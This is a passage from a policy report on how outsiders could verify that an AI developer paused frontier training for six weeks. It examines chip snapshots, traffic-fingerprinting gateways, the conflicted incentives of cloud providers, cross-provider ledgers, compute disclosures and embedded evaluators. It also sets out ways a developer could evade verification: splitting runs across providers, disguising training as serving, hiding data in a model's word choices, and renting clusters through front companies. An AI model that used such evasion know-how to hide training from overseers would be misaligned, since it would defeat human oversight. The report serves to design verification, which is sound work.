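where *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *H* its size in FLOP, *a* the FLOP one chip performs per day, *T* the length of the run in days, *C* the total number of chips, and *f* the number of snapshots per chip per day. For the invented developer, a run at the 10²⁵ limit uses 6,890 of 1,000,000 chips for 42 days. With one snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, about 340 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding a chip that took part. Shavit expected one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three could do this in about six weeks.

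The scheme would suit a halt better than the rules Shavit designed it for. Those rules limited the size of training runs, so a snapshot from early in a run didn't prove a violation, and the guarantee applied only to runs of twice the limit. During the halt, chips outside the permitted cluster may hold only models that the developer finished beforehand. Any snapshot that doesn't match one of those models is suspicious, and inspectors wouldn't need a training transcript to spot it. Snapshots could also expose chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning, if those chips receive new weights after each update. They would miss a developer that generated the attempts with a finished model and stored them for later.

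Shavit presented this as a plan with open problems. Chip makers would have to write and sign the special firmware, many older chips lacked the necessary security features, and the firmware would need to identify which part of a chip's memory held the weights. None of this could be ready for a halt announced a few weeks ahead.

### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

A verifier who taps the network doesn't need to trust the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a cluster must pass. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header where the developer might hide a message. If this requires random numbers, the developer and the verifier each contribute one, so neither can choose the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message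 too.

It then hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that no customer data leaks.

The developer keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the model to see whether it produces the same answers. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Under the paper's deliberately wasteful assumptions, the hard drives needed to store a year of output from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million. For A's 450,000 chips over six weeks, they would cost about €12 million.

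A failed check wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated. Cankaya, who also worked on the gateway design, warns that a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software can also cause a mismatch. The halt will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a breach, but a verifier that always accepts "malfunction" as an explanation lets the developer cheat without consequences. Both sides should therefore agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

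The gateway alone is poorly suited to verifying a short halt. It makes the results of a secret job hard to take out of a cluster, but a developer could load its training data before January 4, train without sending anything out, and collect the new model after February 15. To catch this, the verifier would have to work out how much chip time the declared jobs needed and look for chip time they don't account for.

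The developer could also hide information in a model's answers, by choosing between words that the model considers almost equally likely. The paper estimates that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More predictable serving software would reduce the amount that could leak. The paper also estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration of the gateway, so it couldn't be ready for January either.

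### Providers as shareholders, rivals and suppliers

The verifier must therefore rely heavily on the providers' records in January. Anthropic's suppliers show how complicated a provider's interests can be.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer would lose money if a breach by that developer became public. Amazon and Google were due to own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after its share offering in November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued their stakes at over $300 billion at the offering price. Changes in Anthropic's value can directly affect the providers' profits, and Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holdings in the first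 quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The class of shares that Anthropic created mainly for its business partners carries almost no voting rights, according to its prospectus, so those shares wouldn't let a provider vote to stop a training run.

Suppose a provider discovers a breach. If the news would cost it *L*, the penalty for concealment is *F*, and *q* is the chance that the breach comes out anyway, then reporting costs *L* and silence costs *q*(*L* + *F*) on average. On money alone, reporting is cheaper only if

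*q* > *L*/(*L* + *F*).

A faces a fine of up to $1.8 billion under the halt clause for withholding records. If A owned no shares in the developer and expected to lose only six weeks' rent, or $907 million, it should report a breach whenever it saw more than a one-in-three chance of discovery. If A instead had a stake like Amazon's, worth around $150 billion, and the breach cut the developer's value by 10%, A would lose $15 billion. Silence would then be cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above 89%.

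A fine large enough to deter a provider with a large stake in the developer from signing a false attestation might be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. Making the officer who signs personally liable would help, because that officer may own little of the developer. A better response is to make discovery more likely by installing the verifier's own sensors at these providers' sites first.

A provider may also choose not to run the classifier so that it has no known breach to conceal. The sample attestation therefore makes A liable for skipping agreed checks.

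A provider may also stay silent to keep a large customer, even if it owns no shares in the developer. The pressure depends partly on the contract, since the invented developer could leave C much more easily than A or B. D may be the most vulnerable, because a young company might not survive without its biggest customer. Clouds that resell the developer's models also have more to lose. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. A reseller should also declare how many of its own chips run the developer's models, since those chips might not appear under any of the developer's accounts.

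Rivalry creates the opposite incentive. SpaceX disclosed in its May filing, which Willison quotes, that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents computing to Anthropic. A provider like this would gain if its customer were caught cheating. It would gain even more if it had paused its own training on condition that the customer did the same, because a proven breach would free it to resume. The verifier can expect such a provider to look hard for evidence, but also to present an ambiguous alarm as proof.

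Under the halt clause, missing records can extend the halt, so a rival provider could also hold the developer back by sending its files late. If C were a rival, its maximum fine would be about $605 million, which it might accept to slow a competitor. Daily reports would make this harder, and the clause should let the verifier end the halt on other evidence if a provider, not the developer, is responsible for the missing records.

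Google and Amazon have all these interests, so it is hard to predict which would decide what they do. The size of their stakes suggests that concealment is the greater danger, at least for a breach that would badly damage the company.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to assign blame for a breach. A provider should usually notice a violation on its own machines before an outside verifier does. Suspicion therefore falls on the customer, and also on the provider if it did not report the violation. This gives each provider a reason to report before somebody else does. The rule is fair only if the provider could have noticed the violation, so the verifier should decide beforehand which readings each provider must check and how quickly it must report an alarm.

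The verifier would check a cloud provider's chip count against its suppliers' delivery records, but those suppliers may not be independent of the developer. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock, as part of a $26 billion purchase by suppliers that also include AMD and Broadcom. These companies would lose money if Anthropic's value fell. An electricity supplier is less likely to have a stake in the developer, so the verifier should get meter readings from it rather than from the cloud provider.

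## Combining the records of several providers

Four honest providers can each sign an accurate statement and still miss a forbidden run, because each sees only its own part. Suppose every provider says it would have detected any training job that used 2,000 chips for a day. The invented developer needs 6,890 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, so it could train on about 1,720 at each provider and combine the results. No provider would detect its part. A limit in FLOP would also miss the run if each provider applied it separately, because each would count only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

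Compute structuring means splitting a training run among several cloud providers. The developer can split the run in sequence, by training at one provider for a while and then continuing from the saved model at another, or in parallel, by training a copy of the model at each provider at the same time. It can also disguise training as serving or as something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

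Splitting the run in sequence is the easiest to arrange but hides the least. If the developer moved its run to a new provider every ten and a half days, each provider's total would again be only a quarter of the limit, but each would also see 6,890 chips working together, which is easy to notice. Splitting the run in parallel reduces both the total and the number of chips that each provider sees.

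### Seferis and Fist's detection method

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can measure each job's computation and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
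- Providers check who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps under coded identifiers instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish training a model within about 18 months, because a slower run would be out of date by the time it ended.

Each provider first sorts its jobs by comparing a job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with three thresholds, one for each measure. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else. Any job that the customer declares as training also counts as training. The threshold for total operations is far below the legal one, because small jobs can add up to a training run above the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for a law that applies at 10²⁶.

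The next step is to gather one customer's suspicious jobs from every provider and add them up. The method adds jobs that follow one another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and then both together. If the total computation or combined speed is too high, it triggers an inspection of the customer. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the threshold would be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 2,600 H100-equivalents.

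The speed threshold works well against a developer that splits training into consecutive jobs. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training job by adding fake activity but can't remove the computation, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so a disguised job would still exceed the thresholds.

A lot of honest serving would also pass 10²⁴ operations. The 145,000 chips that serve customers at A's smaller site would do so within hours, and the sorting rule would label them as potentially training, along with most of the developer's fleet. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to need inspecting. That is reasonable for choosing which customers to look at closely, but during the halt the verifier is already looking closely at one customer and needs to know which of its million chips are training.

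The method therefore needs the finer kind of workload classification, based on power, memory and network readings. Rahman and Tajdari likewise write that the original proposal's defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training from the provider that hosts it, because there are then no suspicious jobs to add up.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers already looks dated. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have announced contracts with ten cloud providers between them, and many more could supply the 6,890 chips needed to break the halt's limit. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't significant, and it makes little difference to the arithmetic. But every extra provider has to join the scheme, and any that stays out leaves a gap in the records.

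The 18-month assumption is probably too generous to the evader. Chips, training methods and budgets all improve, so a long run eventually loses to a shorter one that starts later. In a simple model of this effect, the longest worthwhile run lasts

*T* = 1/(*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the current growth factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months.

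A shorter time limit helps the verifier because the developer needs more chips at once to finish a run. At the usual rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 5,300 H100-equivalents over 18 months but 21,000 over 4.5 months. This helps less during a six-week halt, since the developer could do part of a run in secret and finish it openly afterwards.

### Training at several sites

Seferis and Fist note that their method fails if the parallel parts of a run can train almost independently, because the parts then exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. A developer might, for example, train specialised parts of a model separately and join them only at the end. The problem gets worse if the parts can also be small, since a hundred small jobs are harder to find than ten larger ones.

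The updates that copies of a model exchange after each training step are normally about as large as the model itself. By the time Seferis and Fist wrote, researchers had cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion weights, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist doubted that the same methods would work for frontier models. They also argued that even with a thousandfold reduction, a frontier training run would still produce a lot of traffic, at regular intervals that would make it recognisable.

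Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) are more worried. They find in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that less frequent communication makes parallel splitting "significantly more feasible than before". In their example, each training step takes 4 seconds and exchanging updates over the internet takes 60. The chips work 6.25% of the time if the copies of the model exchange updates after every step (4 seconds in every 64), but 97% of the time if they do so every 500 steps (2,000 seconds in every 2,060).

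Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and destinations might reveal such a run, but that detecting it will be difficult unless providers share information. They also expect that developers could disguise the pattern of exchanges. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication than pretraining, because the model may make many attempts for each update to its weights.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Seferis and Fist assume that providers check identities and share reports, and ask whether detection would then work. Kryś and colleagues look at how slowly those arrangements are developing, and refer readers to Seferis and Fist for ideas on what to do. The papers differ mainly on how easily a frontier training run could work with very little communication.

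Later evidence favours Kryś and colleagues. In April, Douillard (2026) announced Decoupled DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with less bandwidth. Separate groups of chips work without waiting for one another, which probably makes their traffic less regular too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results comparable to standard training for several sizes and types of model. The largest published run that Rahman found with this family of methods used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the halt's limit. Nobody has publicly shown that the approach works at frontier scale, although a leading developer might know more than it has published.

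Training at more than one site isn't suspicious in itself, since OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2025 that even small advances in training across several sites could force verifiers to monitor much more invasively, because they could no longer concentrate on the few largest sites.

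Some of the traffic should still be visible during the halt. If four sites trained copies of a model with 500 billion weights (about a terabyte) and exchanged full updates every 500 steps, as in the example above, each site would send about 43 terabytes a day. If all of D's 100,000 chips instead generated text with a model of that size, each running at the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they would produce only about 14 terabytes a day. Newer training methods compress the updates and send far less, so the verifier can't rely on volume alone.

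Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is likely to be ineffective, and recommends chip registries, inspections and whistleblower programmes instead. That assessment concerns small, undeclared sites on ordinary internet connections. It applies well to a cluster that a front company has rented abroad, but less well to providers A to D, which know where the developer's chips are and can measure the traffic entering and leaving each building.

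### Why a named developer is easier to check

A general scheme against structuring has to work out which accounts secretly have the same owner. If ten providers each have 100 large customers, there are about 500,000 pairs of accounts to consider. In the halt, the developer has listed its accounts and every provider has labelled them with the same identifier. Its chips are at eight sites, so there are only 28 pairs of sites to check for unusual traffic.

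The verifier also knows when the halt started and which models the developer had finished by then. Outside the permitted cluster, the developer may not train and has to explain any large job that looks like training. An alarm about an ordinary customer's job often reveals no violation, because that customer may train whatever it likes.

These advantages don't extend to accounts that the developer has left off its list.

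### Who should join the records

The providers shouldn't combine the records themselves, since several of them are competitors and the halt clause forbids showing one provider's records to another. Egan and Heim add that US antitrust law may restrict the exchange of customer information between competitors. They find some reassurance in a joint statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A scheme for sharing information about customers' computing use would still need its own legal advice, or a statute that protects it.

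A regulator with the power to demand records would be the strongest choice, because it could also question cloud providers that the developer never named. However, no US regulator has a general power to do this yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would be an obvious candidate, but Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. Foreign providers might also refuse to send a rival government detailed records about their data centres.

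An auditor appointed by the verifier could start in January, because the developer's waivers already allow the providers to hand over their logs. The auditor would see the original records under the developer's real name, making it easier to follow a discrepancy from one provider to another. It couldn't compel anyone who hasn't signed. It would also hold a very valuable collection of trade secrets, so the developer would reasonably want it to work on isolated computers and delete the records when the retention period ends.

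The third option is a clearing house, which would receive reports about every large customer but see only coded identifiers. Avellar and Grunewald think checks on customers' computing would probably need a platform broadly like this, since evaders could spread their work over several clouds. They compare it to the information-sharing US banks use to detect fraud, citing section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act.

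If each provider hashed its customers' names, anyone with a list of AI companies could hash those names too and see which ones matched. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In one version, provider B scrambles its customer identifiers with a secret key and sends them to provider C, which scrambles them again with its own key. C then scrambles its own list and sends it to B, which does the same. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code, while the other codes reveal nothing useful.

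A clearing house that compares coded customer identifiers from several providers can find a customer that uses the same identifier with more than one of them. A developer and its front company have different names and tax numbers, so the clearing house could link them only if the providers also submitted codes for owners, sources of funding or shared staff. It would also need start and end times, chip counts and traffic between sites, because a six-month total of computing use can't show that one job stopped just as another began elsewhere.

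For the January halt, the auditor is the best choice. Coded identifiers add little when everyone knows who the customer is, and nobody has built the clearing house. The clearing house would be more useful as a permanent institution, ready to search for unlisted accounts when the next halt begins.

### The four-provider ledger

The auditor can combine the usage logs in a ledger that accounts for all the chip-time the developer received:

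chip-time delivered = serving + permitted research + idle and maintenance + residual

The residual is the chip-time that no checked record explains. A million H100-equivalents deliver 42 million chip-days in six weeks, and the providers' allocation logs should add up to almost exactly this figure. Permitted research runs on the 5,000-chip training cluster at A. Activity and power readings identify idle chips, and repair logs explain most of the rest of that column. Chip-time counts as serving only if the provider's classification agrees with the developer's own job records. If two records conflict, the time goes into the residual until somebody resolves the conflict.

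Each chip belongs in exactly one column of the ledger at any moment. The auditor should therefore build the ledger from serial numbers and timestamps. Adding up four summaries instead might count a chip twice if it moved between accounts.

The invented developer's ledger, in chip-days, might look like this at the end of the halt. The last column assumes 40% utilisation, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day.

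| Provider | Delivered | Serving | Permitted research | Idle and maintenance | Residual | Possible computation in the residual (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,900,000 | 17,080,000 | 210,000 | 1,500,000 | 110,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 12,600,000 | 11,510,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 6,300,000 | 5,720,000 | 0 | 520,000 | 60,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 4,200,000 | 3,660,000 | 0 | 380,000 | 160,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
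| **Total** | **42,000,000** | **37,970,000** | **210,000** | **3,400,000** | **420,000** | **1.4 × 10²⁵** |

The records explain 99% of the chip-time. The unexplained time at any one of the four providers is too little for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so each could honestly report that its own was too small to matter, but the combined total is enough for one. The auditor should start with D, where 3.8% of the chip-time is unexplained, compared with less than 1% at each of the others.

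How small the residual has to be depends on the run that the verifier wants to rule out:

| Hidden run | Chip-days it needs | Share of all chip-time |
|---|---|---|
| The 300,000-chip pretraining run, continued for six weeks | 12,600,000 | 30% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,900,000 | 7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 0.7% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.07% |

If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's speed, the last three shares halve. The verifier would then need a residual below 0.35% to rule out a training run at the halt's limit.

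If the other columns are right, a 1% residual is easily small enough to show that the developer didn't continue its big pretraining run, which would have needed 30 times as much chip-time. That would tell outsiders most of what they wanted to know about a promise like Anthropic's. The same ledger isn't enough to confirm that the invented developer kept to its stricter limit, and totals alone seem insufficient to verify a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

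The serving column is the weakest part of the ledger, because it is by far the largest and depends on classification. Suppose each provider's serving figure is typically wrong by 1%. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

√(170,800² + 115,100² + 57,200² + 36,600²) ≈ 217,000 chip-days.

That is less than the 290,000 chip-days needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but uncomfortably close. If all four providers use the same classifier and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the errors add up to about 380,000 chip-days, more than enough for the run. Sharing one classifier would make the providers' results easier to compare, but the auditor should check a sample with a different method.

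A provider could also reduce its residual to zero by labelling every doubtful hour as serving. The auditor should therefore be more suspicious of a residual of exactly zero than of one around 1%, and should ask each provider how it labelled doubtful hours.

### Connected jobs and traffic between sites

Totals don't show how the chip-time was arranged. The ledger's 420,000 unexplained chip-days could be 10,000 neighbouring chips that were busy for the whole six weeks, or a million chips that were each busy for 14 minutes a day. The 10,000 chips could train a model that breaks the limit, and so could the million if they were all busy at the same time. The auditor should therefore look at the unexplained chip-time hour by hour and see which of the chips were exchanging data.

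The same check should cover the chips in the serving and idle columns, since a well-disguised training run wouldn't appear in the residual. Each provider can use its network records to group chips that exchange data steadily, and the developer would have to explain any group above, say, 500 H100-equivalents. Most model copies serving customers run on much smaller groups.

Power meters can help find large synchronised jobs. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises against a site-level meter. Only one worked, and in small training runs it raised the computing needed for the same result by 93–267%. With that increase, a developer would need between 13,300 and 25,300 chips to do the work of 6,890.

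However, splitting the run makes each part harder to detect. A meter covering up to about 34,000 chips could detect the run if all 6,890 of its chips were at one site. If the run were split equally among four providers, each meter could cover only about 8,600 chips, so the verifier would need four times as many meters.

Traffic records can link the parts of a training run split across sites. For each of the 28 pairs of sites, the auditor would compare the bytes that one provider recorded as sent each hour with those the other recorded as received. Serving a model without training also involves moving large files, particularly when the developer copies a new version to every site, but these transfers go mostly one way and then stop. Copies of a model in training have to exchange updates repeatedly. The developer could route these updates through a storage service elsewhere, so the auditor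 should also check the total traffic leaving each serving cluster, to any destination.

Encryption hides what these transfers contain. Without a gateway like the one described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the auditor can see only their volumes, times and destinations, and has to ask the developer about anything unusual.

Neither check would connect parts that exchange nothing during the halt. A developer could train four parts separately, keep each below its provider's detection limit, and combine them in March. The halt clause would count them as one job once they exchanged weights, but by then the halt might be over. Paragraph 10 requires the providers to keep network records for another year, so the transfers should appear in those records, but the auditor would still have to go back and check them.

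## Checking the developer's own records and staff

The developer's own records would show from the first day that the parts of a split training run belong together, because someone at the company has to plan the run, write its code and launch each part.

### What only the developer knows

Providers' records don't show what a job was for or which model it changed. Because the halt clause limits the computation used on each model, the verifier needs the developer's records to work out whether ten small jobs each improved a different model or together took one model past 10²⁵ FLOP.

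Providers see even less of the developer's work on computers that belong to others. Lifland points out a loophole in which a developer uses a rival's models for its own AI research. If the invented developer did this, providers A to D would record only an incoming file. The developer's invoices and staff expense claims would be better evidence.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a system called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD) that would collect much of this information in one database. Developers would regularly publish how they divide up their computing, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The proposal aims to slow AI research by moving chips to other uses, a looser goal than a halt.

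The developer logs every chip-hour it uses, with the type of chip, the period and the user. For a research job, the log also lists the code and datasets, any AI agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For serving, it lists the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. The developer also keeps transcripts, except for customers with "zero data retention", whose prompts and answers it doesn't store.

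Next, the developer converts its different chips to a common unit and uses both AI and staff to sort the jobs. A job counts as capabilities research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it is also safety research. Capabilities research includes experiments, training, and generating or filtering data. The developer also estimates how much of its computing was idle, for example because chips were spares or in new racks.

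Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, along with a version in which the developer has moved most of its research computing to other uses:

| Use | Share of computing | Share after reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
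| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The developer might publish these shares every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category, so that outsiders could judge whether they belonged there. Dean and Larsen want the figures published where a false statement has legal or other consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial reports or a dedicated law. They hope chief executives would then check their own companies' figures more carefully.

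The last step is the audit. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry particularly that a company could use computing outside the company or do capabilities research under another label. Neither requires an outright lie. For example, a manager whose team has run out of research computing may sincerely come to see a borderline project as safety work.

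Larsen and Dean argue that, with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. That figure is an estimate of what stronger audits could achieve, and no one has measured it at a company. In the blog version of the proposal, they say they published it quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

### What a 6% error would mean for a halt

If the developer could misreport 6% of its chip-time without the auditor noticing, it could secretly use the equivalent of 60,000 chips. These could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the halt's limit, in about five days, and about 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times the limit, over the full six weeks. As with the ledger's residual, the share it could misreport unnoticed would have to be below 0.7% to rule out a run at the limit.

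An error of 6% matters much less when the aim is to slow research than when it is to halt training, because a single run above the threshold breaks a halt. Suppose a developer agrees to reduce capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 15%, but actually uses 21%. It has broken the agreement, but it has still given up more than two-thirds of its research computing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A cap that the developer slightly exceeded would presumably still bring much of that delay.

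VCAD could still work well for a narrower promise like Anthropic's, because continuing the hypothetical developer's original pretraining run would take five times the chip-time that a 6% error could hide.

The reporting period is also too long for a strict halt. If the developer published figures every two weeks, the five-day run could end before the next report. VCAD also sorts jobs by whether they advance capabilities, while the halt clause depends on whether they change a model's weights. A job that fine-tunes a model purely for safety might count as "other research" under VCAD but would break the halt if it ran outside the permitted cluster.

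Cankaya, writing about international agreements, also expects that verifying only aggregates, such as the share of computing used for training, won't be enough. The verifier should ask for the log behind the percentages and receive it daily. To verify the halt, the log needs three more fields: the serial numbers of the chips, whether the job changed any weights, and the model whose weights it changed. The serial numbers let the auditor match each entry to a provider's records.

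### Evaluators inside the company

To check the log properly, somebody independent has to see the code and talk to the people who ran it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

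Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, speak to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

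A promise to halt training would presumably count as a safety commitment, so evaluators could check it under this arrangement. But METR has not set out to verify halts. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether models are misaligned, whether a developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Anthropic would probably have to ask METR to verify a halt and agree with METR on what it could publish.

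Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions and disclosed that the redactions affected them.

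Anthropic considers information about computing and training commercially sensitive, and a verifier would rely on this information to confirm a halt. The public might therefore get a one-line verdict with little of the evidence behind it. That would still be much better than relying on the company's word alone, if people trust the verifier.

Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

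METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

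Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

The developer's power to revoke evaluators' access seems less important in a six-week halt than in permanent oversight. A developer that threw out its evaluators in the third week would look guilty, as long as they were free to announce that they had left. Staffing is a more serious problem. METR's October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, for about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six people could put in slightly more time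 than that during a six-week halt, enough to investigate a sample of the jobs on a million chips but not every job.

AI can help the evaluators read the records, but it is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which left about 1,300 transcripts. A model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as a model of the same size does to write one. Reviewing everything the developer's models wrote would therefore take a fleet of chips nearly as large as the one that wrote it, unless the reviewer was a much smaller model. The evaluators would have to review samples and check some of the AI's findings by hand.

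OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The assessors can see some of OpenAI's source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

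Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction on publishing would be a problem in a halt. The verifier should at least be able to act on an employee's account before the company confirms it, for example by asking a provider for the logs of a particular building.

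### Staff, code and paperwork

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments might use to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. Many of them, such as sting operations and monitoring of chip factories, don't suit a halt by one company. The table gives rough ratings for those that do. The paper has no separate entries for staff assignments or checkpoints, but an auditor could ask for both under its recordkeeping proposal.

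| Measure | What it adds to the providers' records | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Statements signed by several employees | More people whom the verifier can hold responsible for a lie | Low |
| Whistleblower channel | Tips about unlisted clusters and disguised jobs | Low |
| Records of staff assignments | Who is working on training, and who has stopped | Moderate |
| Job logs and code changes on request | The stated purpose of a job and the model it changed | Moderate |
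| Interviews | Explanations that the verifier can compare with the records | Moderate |
| AI-assisted code review | Whether a program can update a model's weights | High, unless only the findings leave the company |
| Monitoring software on staff computers | Plans and work that nobody logged | Very high |

The signed statements take little effort to collect. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions sign, but expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. At the invented developer, the signers could be the heads of pretraining, serving, finance and security, plus an engineer the verifier picks at random.

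Whistleblowers could reveal facts that no log contains, such as the use of a front company to rent chips abroad. The chance of a report depends on how many people know about the hidden run. If 50 employees know, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it during the halt, the chance that at least one will is 64%. If only five know, the chance falls to 10%.

Money and legal protection could raise these odds. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue were fined the maximum under the halt clause, a whistleblower paid the same share would receive $150–450 million. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides up its computing.

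The interviews should start with people who would have to know about a large run, such as those who schedule jobs on the clusters or are called at night when a job fails. The verifier should choose whom to interview and talk to each one separately. To protect their privacy, questions should cover only their work during the halt.

Records of staff assignments help the verifier decide what to investigate. In a halt like Anthropic's, the verifier could check whether staff who had moved to safety and security work had lost permission to launch training jobs, and whether the pretraining team still had an on-call rota. The records are less useful for confirming that training has stopped, since a small team could keep a run going after everyone else had moved.

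They also become less informative as AI takes over the work. Scher expects that AI systems may come to do most AI research, which would leave fewer people with anything to report. The verifier would then depend more on VCAD's records linking AI agents to the jobs they launch.

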